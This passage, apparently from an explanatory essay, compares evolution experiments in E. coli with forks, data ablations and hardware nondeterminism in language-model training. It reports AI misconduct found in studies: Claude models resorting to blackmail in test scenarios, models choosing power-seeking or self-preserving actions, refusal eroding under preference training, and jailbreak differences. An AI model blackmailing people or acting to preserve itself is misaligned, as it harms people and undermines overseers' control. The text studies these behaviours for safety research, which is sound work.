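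Quandt and colleagues identified one such mutation in *gltA*, a gene for an enzyme of central metabolism. *E. coli* excretes acetate while it grows on glucose and consumes the acetate afterwards, and the mutation improved this second stage. In one of two clones from generation 25,000, it raised fitness by about 3.5 per cent in the normal medium. In the other, it helped only when the researchers added acetate. The mutation also helped keep the first, weak citrate users from dying out. But once the cells could use citrate well, it slowed their growth, and new mutations in the gene reduced the enzyme's activity below its original level. Researchers doing an analytic replay can't find this kind of potentiation by looking for traits that resemble the outcome, since the mutation spread for a reason unrelated to citrate.

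Leon and colleagues asked how useful the *citT* change would have been if it had arisen earlier. They inserted a copy of the gene with the new switch into the ancestor and into clones from many dates, then made each altered strain compete with its unaltered twin. In the ancestor, the change raised fitness by about 1 per cent, which is close to the smallest difference that such a competition can detect. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later clones. Five of them lost more than 20 per cent of their fitness, and the two that the researchers examined closely took much longer to start growing in fresh medium. In the genetic background where citrate use evolved, the change raised fitness by about 2.4 per cent.

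So citrate use was probably slightly beneficial at the start, became harmful in some lineages as they adapted to the flask, and later became beneficial again in the lineage that succeeded. Leon and colleagues argue that competition blocked citrate use in the early generations, when other mutations could increase fitness by 10 per cent or more. A cell that gained 1 per cent from citrate had little chance of surviving long enough to acquire the *dctA* mutation. By generation 31,000 adaptation had slowed, and a small advantage could last longer. To test whether the surrounding bacteria had made citrate use more valuable, they also mixed the competitors into the population from generation 31,000 at a ratio of 1 to 99, but the advantage was no larger there.

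This account doesn't fully explain the replays. Competition from better glucose users can explain why early bacteria failed in the flasks, but the plates contained no glucose, and 8.4 trillion ancestral cells still produced no citrate users on them. The competition experiments measured how the mutation affected fitness once it existed, whereas the plates also tested how often the necessary mutations arose. Potentiation may have involved changes in both the mutation's fitness effect and how often the necessary mutations arose.

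### Was it only the conditions?

In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich objected that citrate use wasn't hard to evolve. They put *E. coli* under direct selection, in media where citrate was the main food, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first steps took as few as 12 generations, and the mutations were of the same general kind as in the LTEE. They concluded that the LTEE's long wait was an artefact of its conditions. In a later letter, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) acknowledge that no further case has arisen in the LTEE in another 20 years.

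Blount and Lenski replied in 2016 that they had claimed only that citrate use was contingent under the LTEE's conditions. That answers the main objection. Direct selection shows that bacteria without the LTEE's history can evolve the trait, but it can't explain why early and late bacteria from one population gave different results when researchers treated them alike. The objection still has some force against treating the case as evidence that major innovations generally depend on long histories.

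The presence or absence of glucose does not fully explain the difference between the two sets of results, because Blount, Borland and Lenski's plates also applied direct selection. The methods differed in other ways, including how long the cells could keep dividing before the right mutations arose. The rate at which a trait reappears therefore depends on the conditions as well as the starting point. Likewise, in training, a behaviour that seldom arises without reward may appear quickly when a grader rewards it directly.

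### The less fit lineage that won

An analytic replay can also test whether the winner of a competition was lucky. In one LTEE population, two kinds of bacteria were competing at generation 500. The kind that had taken over by generation 1,500 was about 6 per cent less fit at generation 500 than the kind that died out. If that gap had stayed the same, the eventual winners would have disappeared within about 350 generations. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) went back to the frozen sample to find out why the winners survived.

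They revived two clones of each kind and started ten populations from each clone. After 883 generations, they took one clone from each of the 40 populations and made the winners' descendants compete against the losers' descendants. The winners' descendants were now about 2.1 per cent fitter on average, so the original victory had not been pure luck, although some of the losers' descendants still beat some of the winners'. The winners were more evolvable, meaning they had better prospects for further adaptation.

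Sequencing suggested a reason. The gene *spoT*, which regulates many other genes, had mutated in 6 of the 20 clones descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers. That could have been a coincidence or a side effect of some other difference, so Woods and colleagues inserted a *spoT* mutation into both winners and losers. The mutation greatly increased the winners' fitness but had no significant effect on the losers'.

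They then traced the difference to another gene, *topA*, in which both kinds already had a beneficial mutation. The two mutations changed neighbouring amino acids. When the researchers put each version into the ancestor, the *spoT* mutation kept its full benefit alongside the winners' version but lost most or all of it alongside the losers'. The losers had adapted faster at first, but in a way that left them little or nothing to gain from a later *spoT* mutation. Since only 6 of the 20 winning clones had a *spoT* mutation, other interactions probably also contributed.

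### Forking a training run

Forks of a training run avoid some of these difficulties. An LTEE flask holds hundreds of millions of cells, and a clone picked from a frozen sample may belong to a lineage that was never going to evolve the trait, whereas a checkpoint holds one model. Late forks also need little compute, since twenty forks from a checkpoint nine-tenths of the way through a run use about as much as two full runs.

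An early test of this kind used image-recognition networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked when in training a network's destination becomes fixed. They trained a network to step *k*, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and different random alterations to the images. Then they checked whether both copies had ended in the same low-loss region, using the straight line between their final weights. If the two sets of weights are W₁ and W₂, each point on that line is a blend,

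αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two copies' weights. The researchers measured the error of the blended networks along the line and compared the worst one with the two endpoints:

barrier = highest error on the line − average error of the two copies.

If each copy misclassifies 8 per cent of images and the worst blend misclassifies 40 per cent, the barrier is 32 percentage points, and the copies have ended in separate regions. If the barrier is close to zero, they have ended in the same region. Repeating the test for different values of *k* shows the value at which the copies stop separating.

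According to the summary in *Model Merging* (2026), standard image networks become stable early in training, after which changing the order of the data no longer moves them to a different region. This stability also affects pruning, the removal of weights that a network can do without. Frankle and colleagues found that the smallest pruned networks could be trained to full accuracy only if the full network had already become stable.

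In those forks, every batch after step *k* could differ. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to Gould's altered replay, a single slight change to an otherwise identical history. It found an initial "chaotic" phase of training in which even extremely small perturbations reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge. The effect diminished rapidly as training went on. A disturbance too small to matter late in training, such as a rounding error, can therefore lead to different weights if it occurs early.

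Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same thing. For example, if two units in a layer swap places, along with all their connections, the network's output doesn't change. Kwok and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the weights and the barrier between the networks before and after matching corresponding units. They also compared the networks' internal activity. Early perturbations led to distinct low points of the loss, so the divergence was more than a relabelling of units.

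The barrier depends on average error, which is hardly affected by a tendency that appears in one request out of a thousand. Two forks could share a low-loss region and still differ in such a tendency, so a low barrier doesn't show that everything about a model was settled early. To find out when a disposition became likely, researchers have to count how often the forks show it, as they have for a model's admission of failure after forking a reinforcement-learning run at step 150.

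The counts need careful reading even then. Researchers usually fork a run because it produced something interesting, and in such a run the probability of the outcome must have risen at some point. In other runs it must have fallen. If an outcome has a probability of 1/12 at the start, then its probability at any later step, averaged over all the ways the run could have gone, is still 1/12. Suppose that one run in twelve reaches a state where the probability is 1/2. The other eleven must then average 1/22, because

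(1/12 × 1/2) + (11/12 × 1/22) = 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12.

Restarting some of the unsuccessful runs from saved points would show whether they lost the possibility of succeeding early or kept it to the end. The citrate replays used bacteria only from the successful population, so they don't show this for the other eleven.

A fork can show when an outcome became likely, but not why. Thousands of updates may separate two checkpoints, and any of them could be the cause, as could a change in the learning rate over the same interval. Testing a cause requires a further intervention, as it did for *spoT*. A researcher could return to the earlier checkpoint, withhold or replace a suspected batch of data, and see whether the outcome still becomes likely.

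### Equal scores, different responses

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, combined a fork with an intervention of this sort. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. From it they made six branches and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1 per cent of what the model had already read. The branches differed only in the source of this final window:

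- ordinary web text;
- web text chosen with a different filter;
- mathematical web text;
- synthetic educational text;
- discussions of how AI models should behave;
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them.

All six then went through the same post-training. They first learned to imitate good replies to 100,000 requests, including refusals of harmful ones, and afterwards performed almost identically on tests of refusal, ability and instruction-following. They then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other, with a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. The pairs rewarded general helpfulness and did not target safety, and the models became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

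Lu and colleagues measured that loss separately from the level at which each branch began:

erosion = refusal rate before DPO − refusal rate after DPO.

The web branch lost an average of 32.2 percentage points across three sets of harmful requests, and the safety branch lost 24.0. The gap was widest on one set, where they lost 51.9 and 35.7 points respectively. Ordinary tests before DPO would not have revealed this difference, since the safety branch refused no more often than the web branch at that stage.

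The result also held with reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues used it to teach both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached about 59 per cent accuracy. During this training, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. As with the *spoT* mutation, the effect of the same later event depended on what had come before.

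The content of the final window mattered. Discussions of how AI should behave contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the safety text probably did not work simply by repeating refusal phrases. The order of the text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. On the set with the widest gap, refusal fell by 34.8 points when the safety text came last and by 50.7 when it came first. Later training had largely erased the effect of the earlier text, a plain case of path dependence.

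The protection was less useful because the safety branch also refused more harmless requests. It had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about when to do so. The three seeds behind each average varied the post-training and evaluation, but each final window seems to have been trained only once, so chance during that window could account for part of a difference between two branches. Chance is less likely to be the whole explanation because a second model family gave a similar result, although its branches did not start from equal refusal rates.

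The effect also faded in models with more pretraining. With the same 500-million-token window, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal in the model forked at 49 billion tokens and 3.0 in the one forked at 504 billion, where the variation between seeds was larger than the effect. At about 4 trillion tokens it preserved only 0.5. When Lu and colleagues kept the early fork and shortened the window, 50 million tokens still had a clear effect and 5 million had almost none. The effect seems to depend on the size of the window relative to all the training before it. The 500-million-token window was about 1 per cent of the training before the early fork. The same share of 4 trillion tokens would be 40 billion, and nobody has yet tested whether a final window of that size would have the same effect.

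## Changing the earlier history or the training data

A historical difference experiment tests how far different histories constrain later change, whereas forks show when a single run's history made an outcome likely. By generation 2,000 of the LTEE, each of its twelve populations had adapted to glucose independently. In *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*, Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995) took one clone from each population and used it to found three new populations. All 36 then evolved for 1,000 generations in the same medium, except that maltose replaced glucose.

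Travisano and colleagues used the three replicate populations from each clone to divide the variation into shares due to adaptation, chance and history. If populations from the same clone differ, the difference arose by chance during the maltose phase. If all three populations from one clone differ from all three from another, the cause is probably the clones' earlier history. The clones differed widely in fitness on maltose at the start, but their descendants had reached similar fitness by the end. History had more influence on cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness.

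Later experiments often found the same convergence in fitness, but with more traces of the earlier history left in the genes. In *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013) studied 60 lineages of a plant virus, all descended from one clone. Each lineage had gone through 15 transfers, either on a single host species or alternating between two, and had generally become better at infecting the plants it grew on. The researchers then put all 60 through another 15 transfers on tobacco. Most effects of the earlier hosts on the viruses' infectivity and the harm they did to plants disappeared, but 68 of the 94 earlier mutations remained. The sequences had also diverged further, since most of the 113 new mutations each appeared in only one lineage. Tobacco was an easy test of convergence, though, because the original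 virus was probably already adapted to it.

Earlier history can also affect later fitness. In *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016) let 16 populations of *E. coli* evolve for 1,000 generations, four on each of four foods, and then moved them all to one new environment for another 1,000. The populations from acetate ended up fitter than those from gluconate, despite starting the second phase with similar fitness. The genes that mutated in the second phase did not seem to depend on the earlier food, the reverse of the virus result. But the researchers found only 31 new mutations, too few to rule out a modest dependence.

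The length and kind of separation may explain some of the disagreement. Blount and colleagues conclude from their survey that selection is less able to make populations converge the longer they have been apart and the more their environments have differed. Travisano's clones had been apart for only 2,000 generations, in identical flasks. Smith, Smith and colleagues report in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that both distant ancestry and recent adaptation affect fitness, but that only recent adaptation does so predictably.

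### Swapping the second phase between two models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a similar two-phase experiment on language models. They studied cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate. They scored each bias by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version containing a misleading element. Scores run from −1 to 1, and positive scores match the usual human bias.

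The researchers chose two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that behaved differently after their original instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. On one test of whether believable conclusions distort judgements of logic, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. The researchers then trained each pretrained model separately on each set of instruction data, using three seeds per combination, and compared the patterns across 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. Changing the seed moved individual scores but affected the overall pattern less.

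The two pretrained models differed in size and architecture as well as in their pretraining text, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. Itzhak and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights in the second phase, which may have limited the influence of the instruction data. But they found a similar pattern in versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, whose developers had trained all the weights.

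### How to run a data ablation

A data ablation, which tests one part of a history at a time, has four steps:

1. Choose the data suspected of causing a disposition, and decide in advance how to measure the disposition.
2. Remove the data, or replace it with other text, so that both versions of the training set provide the same number of tokens.
3. Retrain with several seeds, starting from a point before the model had seen any of the suspected data.
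4. Train a similar number of models on the unchanged data, also with several seeds, and compare the two groups.

The unchanged reruns show how much the models would have varied anyway. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text, with five pretraining runs of a 400-million-weight model on each. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004. The lowest score on the better text was 0.148, above the highest score on the other, 0.145. Only 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five put the five highest scores in one group, so a separation this complete would have about a 0.8% chance of occurring if the two texts were equally good.

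Reusing the original seed doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. The same random numbers applied to a shorter list produce a different shuffle, so removing even a few documents can change the order of all the others. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of models that predict the results of training runs, the researchers removed 180 training examples related to their test data and retrained with the same three seeds. On test runs unrelated to the removed examples, one version of the model lost 0.19 on the skill score and another gained 0.12, although the gain was within the margin of error. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish the effect of the removal from other variation in training. One way to keep the order is to replace each removed document with a neutral one of the same length.

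Removing documents can also change the balance of topics. A filter for dangerous biology will discard some ordinary biology, and the retrained model may behave differently because it was trained on less science. Filling the gap with more of the remaining text keeps the amount of training equal, but the model is then trained on some documents twice. Researchers also need to check general ability, because a model that has become worse at understanding questions may stop giving a bad answer without having lost the tendency behind it.

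An ablation can also remove too little. According to *DETER* (2026), a model's loss on a filtered topic falls quickly if even a few documents on that topic get past the filter. An ablation that appears to show no effect may therefore have left the cause in the training data.

Restoring withheld data is a further check on whether its absence caused a difference between models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment, with three seeds, on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers withheld viral proteins from one version, which then did worse than the unfiltered version at predicting laboratory results for viral proteins, by 0.116 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match in ranking. After training on the withheld sequences, the filtered version no longer did worse. If the deficit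 had come from an accident of the filtered runs, restoring the data would have been less likely to remove it.

### Opinions that followed the data, the path and the seed

A researcher can also vary the amount of the suspected data in small steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues did this with answers to American opinion surveys in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). They compared pairs of groups that differed by party, education or religion, such as Democrats and Republicans, and kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed. For each pair, they built eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points.

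They trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B) along five paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers. Four of the paths continued with DPO, with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, or with both in either order. The main measure was

agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ answers matching either group.

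A score of 0.5 means that the model's answers agree equally with both groups. If 60 per cent of the training answers come from group 1 and the score is 0.72, the model has amplified the imbalance by 0.12.

The table shows results for Llama on questions about party, where group 1 is the Democrats. In this comparison, the stages before the last one used evenly balanced data. Liu and colleagues picked these models because their agreement scores were similar, so the first two columns of results show how much imbalance each path needed to reach those scores. The last column gives the typical standard deviation between three seeds across all eleven mixtures.

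| Path | Democratic share in last stage → agreement | Republican-leaning mixture → agreement | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60% → 0.72 | 40% → 0.26 | 0.042 |
| SFT, DPO | 60% → 0.75 | 40% → 0.24 | 0.023 |
| SFT, GRPO | 60% → 0.70 | 40% → 0.24 | 0.025 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 80% → 0.74 | 30% → 0.22 | 0.036 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 60% → 0.77 | 40% → 0.25 | 0.056 |

The direction of the preference followed the data. Agreement rose with the share of answers from group 1 in all three models, on all five paths and with all three seeds. The shift was weaker but in the same direction on questions the training had not covered.

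The strength of the preference depended on the training path. With DPO before GRPO, the Llama model reached an agreement of 0.74 only when 80 per cent of the answers were Democratic, so it did not amplify the imbalance at that mixture. With GRPO before DPO, it reached 0.77 at 60 per cent. In the other four rows of the table, raising the Democratic share from 40 to 60 per cent increased agreement by about 0.5. This is many times the spread between seeds, which ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across all the models and paths. Liu and colleagues measured this spread only for party, so the education and religion results lack the same check.

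They also ran what amounts to a historical difference experiment. They used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama different starting preferences, with agreement ranging from 0.00 to 0.99, and then trained them all further on new mixtures. A second round of SFT largely erased the starting differences, much as maltose did for the bacteria, and a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy to equal agreement. But after DPO on balanced data, the copies stayed close to their starting agreement. On some paths that included GRPO, no mixture could bring the most extreme copies to 0.5.

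Models that had reached the same agreement could still differ because of their earlier training. Liu and colleagues told neutral models to ignore their earlier instructions and choose the answer of the group they favoured less. Among models with two stages of training, 58 per cent of the relevant answers flipped if the model had been neutral after its first stage, compared with only 7 per cent if it had first leaned clearly Republican and 5 per cent if it had first leaned clearly Democratic. An ordinary test of opinions would not have revealed this difference, just as a measurement of fitness would not have revealed the mutations that the plant viruses retained.

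It is less clear that the models had learned political values. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the relation between the training mixture and agreement usually reversed too. The models had apparently learned in part to prefer high or low option numbers, which on many survey questions run from one end of a scale to the other. This may also explain some of the shift on questions outside the training data. The experiment is still good evidence that data and path shape the tendencies a model learns.

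### Text about AI in pretraining

Several researchers have suggested that stories and warnings about dangerous AI might teach models to behave dangerously. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed text about AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. They replaced this text, which was 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining data, by repeating some of what remained. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added about 1 per cent synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. One model's documents showed the AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

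They then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as by serving the AI's own power or survival at people's expense. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Covered situations (%) | Other situations (%) |
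|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

The effect of the aligned stories is too large to dismiss easily as chance, and it carried over to situations the stories did not cover. The effect of the misaligned stories is much less convincing. Random choices would score 50 per cent, so a rise from 45 to 51 per cent might just mean that the model's choices had become more random, and the score did not rise in the other situations.

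The filtered model's result lies between these two in strength. Tice and colleagues trained each version once, because a run took about 20,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. Their error bars measure variation between wordings of the prompt, not between runs. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models of similar size with different seeds, and the models' scores on five ordinary tests had standard deviations of about 2 points or less. A drop of 14 or 18 points would be surprising by that standard, but nobody has measured the spread between seeds on the test Tice and colleagues used. The filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so the drop doesn't show that negative portrayals were responsible.

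Adding the aligned stories throughout pretraining also reshuffled the other data and reduced the model's general ability somewhat. After identical post-training, that model scored 74 per cent on an easy science test, compared with 85 for the ordinary model. Adding the stories later avoids the reshuffling. Tice and colleagues trained the finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from stories about aligned AI. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, close to the 13.2 per cent for the model trained on such stories from the beginning.

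The model trained on ordinary text came from an earlier study, so one lucky or unlucky run could affect the results of both studies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had pretrained it for *Deep Ignorance*, to compare it with models whose data had been filtered to remove text on dangerous biology. In one filtered version, they replaced some of the removed documents with science text that a classifier had approved, to keep the share of science about the same. The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological weapons but no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of further training on it. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attacks on the models, but they do not report how much the results vary when pretraining is repeated.

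Removing this data changed the models' knowledge more than their behavior. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it readily. Adding documents with deliberately wrong biology was no substitute for filtering. The false documents often raised scores on the dangerous questions, possibly because they helped the models exploit clues in the wording of the tests.

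### Needed here, or effective elsewhere

If a disposition disappears when researchers remove some data, but remains in reruns that keep the data, then the data was needed for it with that model, mixture of text and post-training. If the disposition weakens but doesn't disappear, researchers can conclude only that the data contributed to it. Tice and colleagues' filtered model still made misaligned choices in 31 per cent of the covered situations, so text about AI was evidently not needed for all of those choices. If removing the data changes nothing, the data may still have been capable of producing the disposition, and other text may have produced it instead.

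Whether the same data would produce the disposition in other training recipes is a separate question. Adding the data to a model that lacks the disposition tests this better than removing data does, but the result can depend on the training that follows. Before post-training, a model that had read stories of misaligned AI made slightly more misaligned choices than the ordinary model in the situations the stories covered. After both models received the same post-training, it made fewer than the ordinary model. A researcher who tested only the finished models would have concluded that the stories reduced misaligned choices. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

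Scale can also reverse a result. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that models trained on unfiltered web text can outperform those trained on filtered text, but only if they are large enough and trained for long enough. The safety text that Lu and colleagues added near the end of pretraining lost nearly all its effect in models already trained on much more text. To argue that some data generally produces a disposition, researchers would have to add it to the training of models of several sizes, with different pretraining and later stages, and find the disposition in most of them.

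### Tracing a habit back from a finished model

Developers often have to work backwards from an unwanted habit in a finished model to its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's replies, usually in metaphors. By the time of GPT-5.4, two-thirds of the mentions were in replies to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, although these made up only 2.5 per cent of all replies. Nerdy replies therefore mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other replies did.

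That alone could have been an effect of the personality's instructions, which asked for playful language. So OpenAI compared pairs of answers to the same task from reinforcement learning, one with a goblin or gremlin and one without. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the answer with the creature. During training, goblins also became more common in answers produced without the Nerdy instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when it trained later models on replies from earlier ones. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more often, and its fine-tuning data contained many such mentions.

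This is strong circumstantial evidence with a plausible mechanism, but OpenAI does not report retraining a model with only that reward removed. To fix the problem, it retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If the goblins disappear from later models, the three changes together will have worked, but nobody will know whether removing the reward was the one that mattered.

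Anthropic faced a more serious version of the problem when Claude models resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. The company considered three explanations: its training for good behaviour had accidentally encouraged it, some other part of training had generalised badly, or the training for good behaviour had left a gap that the model filled with tendencies from pretraining. Anthropic now thinks the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the relevant training examples came from ordinary chat, and none showed a model using tools to carry out a task, as the blackmail tests did. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the original behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to preserve itself.

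Anthropic then added training data in which fictional AI characters in similar situations choose differently and explain their reasons. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the blackmail test. This is good evidence that Anthropic found a remedy, at least for that test, but the remedy could have worked whatever caused the behaviour. Testing whether the hostile stories caused it would require pretraining a comparable model without them, giving it the old post-training, and seeing whether it still resorted to blackmail. The closest published experiment is by Tice and colleagues, whose filtered model was far smaller than Claude and only had to choose between two written options.

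## Rounding errors and hardware: why the same seed can give a different model

To find out whether some data caused a model's habit, a researcher would ideally repeat the original training exactly and change only that data. This is rarely possible on ordinary hardware, where a second run with the same code, data and seed usually ends with different weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that train most models do not always add numbers in the same order.

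### How the order of a sum changes the result

In binary, a number such as 0.1 would need infinitely many digits, so a computer stores the nearest value that its number format can hold. Every addition rounds its result in the same way. Double precision, the usual format for everyday calculations, keeps about 16 significant digits and gives

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001,

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

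Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition, the rounded kind that computers perform, is not associative, meaning that the way numbers are grouped can change their sum. In (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, the first step gives 0.30000000000000004, and the small excess carries over into the final sum. In 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), the first step gives exactly 0.5, so the excess never arises.

Models usually train in coarser formats, where the effect can be much larger. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can represent above 1 is 1.0078125. If a program adds 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adds 1, the total is more than halfway to that next number and rounds up to it. If the program starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1. The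 two results differ by nearly 0.8 per cent. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer for these numbers, though not for all numbers.

Computing a single number in a gradient can require adding contributions from thousands of tokens. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps, but many workers adding in pairs at the same time need only ten rounds, so GPUs divide up their sums. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of addition. Each thread, the smallest unit of work, adds up the values it holds. Threads then combine their totals in groups (of 32 on Nvidia's chips), and finally the groups combine theirs. The number of threads and the number of values per thread determine which numbers are added together first, and therefore how the sum rounds. Programmers or automatic tuning software choose these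 settings for speed.

A fixed arrangement would still give the same bits every time. Results vary between runs on one machine mainly because some programs let each thread add its total to a shared one as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, this problem arises mostly in the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the gradient.

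### From the last digit to a different model

A slightly different gradient produces slightly different weights. The next gradient depends on those weights, so it differs too, even if the next batch of text is identical. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how quickly such differences grow. They started three pretraining runs of a model with a billion weights, using the same starting weights, seed, code and settings, and compared the runs step by step. Their measure was

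relative distance = length of (weights A − weights B) ÷ length of weights B,

where the length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.

After one step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights already differed, and the relative distance between two runs' weights was about 2.5 parts in a million. After 100 steps, the distance was about 2 per cent, nearly 8,000 times as large. It was almost the same whether the two runs shared a machine or used separate machines with the same kind of GPU. The training log printed the loss to only four digits, so the runs looked identical there at first, and the first visible difference came between steps 7 and 26.

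Chang and colleagues also repeated an entire pretraining run with its original seed. After 2,500 of the 69,369 steps, the distance between the rerun and the original was 86 per cent of the distance between runs with different seeds, and by the end it was 94 per cent.

Networks with different weights can still behave alike. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 100 small image classifiers for each source of variation and compared their behaviour. Two networks disagreed on an average of 10.5 per cent of test images when only low-level rounding varied, and 10.7 per cent when only the starting weights varied. The standard deviation of accuracy was also nearly the same, at 0.22 and 0.23 percentage points. Changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allowed produced roughly as much variation in performance,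 so a tiny early disturbance was enough to change the trained network, as in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues.

An exact restart from a checkpoint reproduces the original run only if the whole system is deterministic. On ordinary hardware, forks can diverge even if the researcher changes nothing. Chang and colleagues ran short post-training tests in which two runs with the same starting model and seed had different losses from the third step.

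### Differences between machines

Moving a run to other hardware introduces more differences. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn trained a language model, Open-1B, so that other people could check its training on many kinds of machine. This required fixing the order of every sum and dealing with four other sources of variation.

| Source | What can differ | Remedy in Open-1B |
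|---|---|---|
| Fused operations | Some programs round once when computing a × b + c, and others also round after the multiplication | Round twice everywhere |
| Values near zero | Some chips keep extremely small numbers, and others replace them with zero | Replace them with zero everywhere |
| Random-number generators | The same seed gives different sequences on different chips, or when a chip divides the work differently | Compute each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence |
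| Data order | The order of the batches changes with the number of processors | Define one sequence of text first, then divide it among the processors |

A computer that keeps only two significant digits can get two different answers for 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2. If it rounds the product, 1.21, to 1.2 before subtracting, it gets 0. A fused operation subtracts from the unrounded product and gives 0.01.

Differences in how systems handle fused operations and values near zero usually change a run only slightly at first, and the change then has to grow. A different random sequence or data order changes the run from the start, as a new seed would. Two laboratories could therefore report the same seed but in effect have used different ones.

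### Does refusal behaviour repeat?

Chang and colleagues used their reruns in a larger test of models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. They started with 75 models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 collections of text, with three seeds for each collection. They gave each model the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each of these then answered the same set of requests 20 times. A model's refusal profile lists, for each request, the share of its answers that failed to refuse.

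They compared profiles by their correlation, which is 1 if two profiles rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. But 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate. A model that refuses a certain request half the time might fail 8 times in one set of 20 answers and 12 times in the next, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. The researchers corrected for this with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

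corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

To estimate a model's reliability, they divided its 20 answers to each request into two sets of ten and correlated the two resulting profiles. Ten answers give a noisier profile than 20, so they adjusted the result *h* upwards:

reliability = 2*h* ÷ (1 + *h*).

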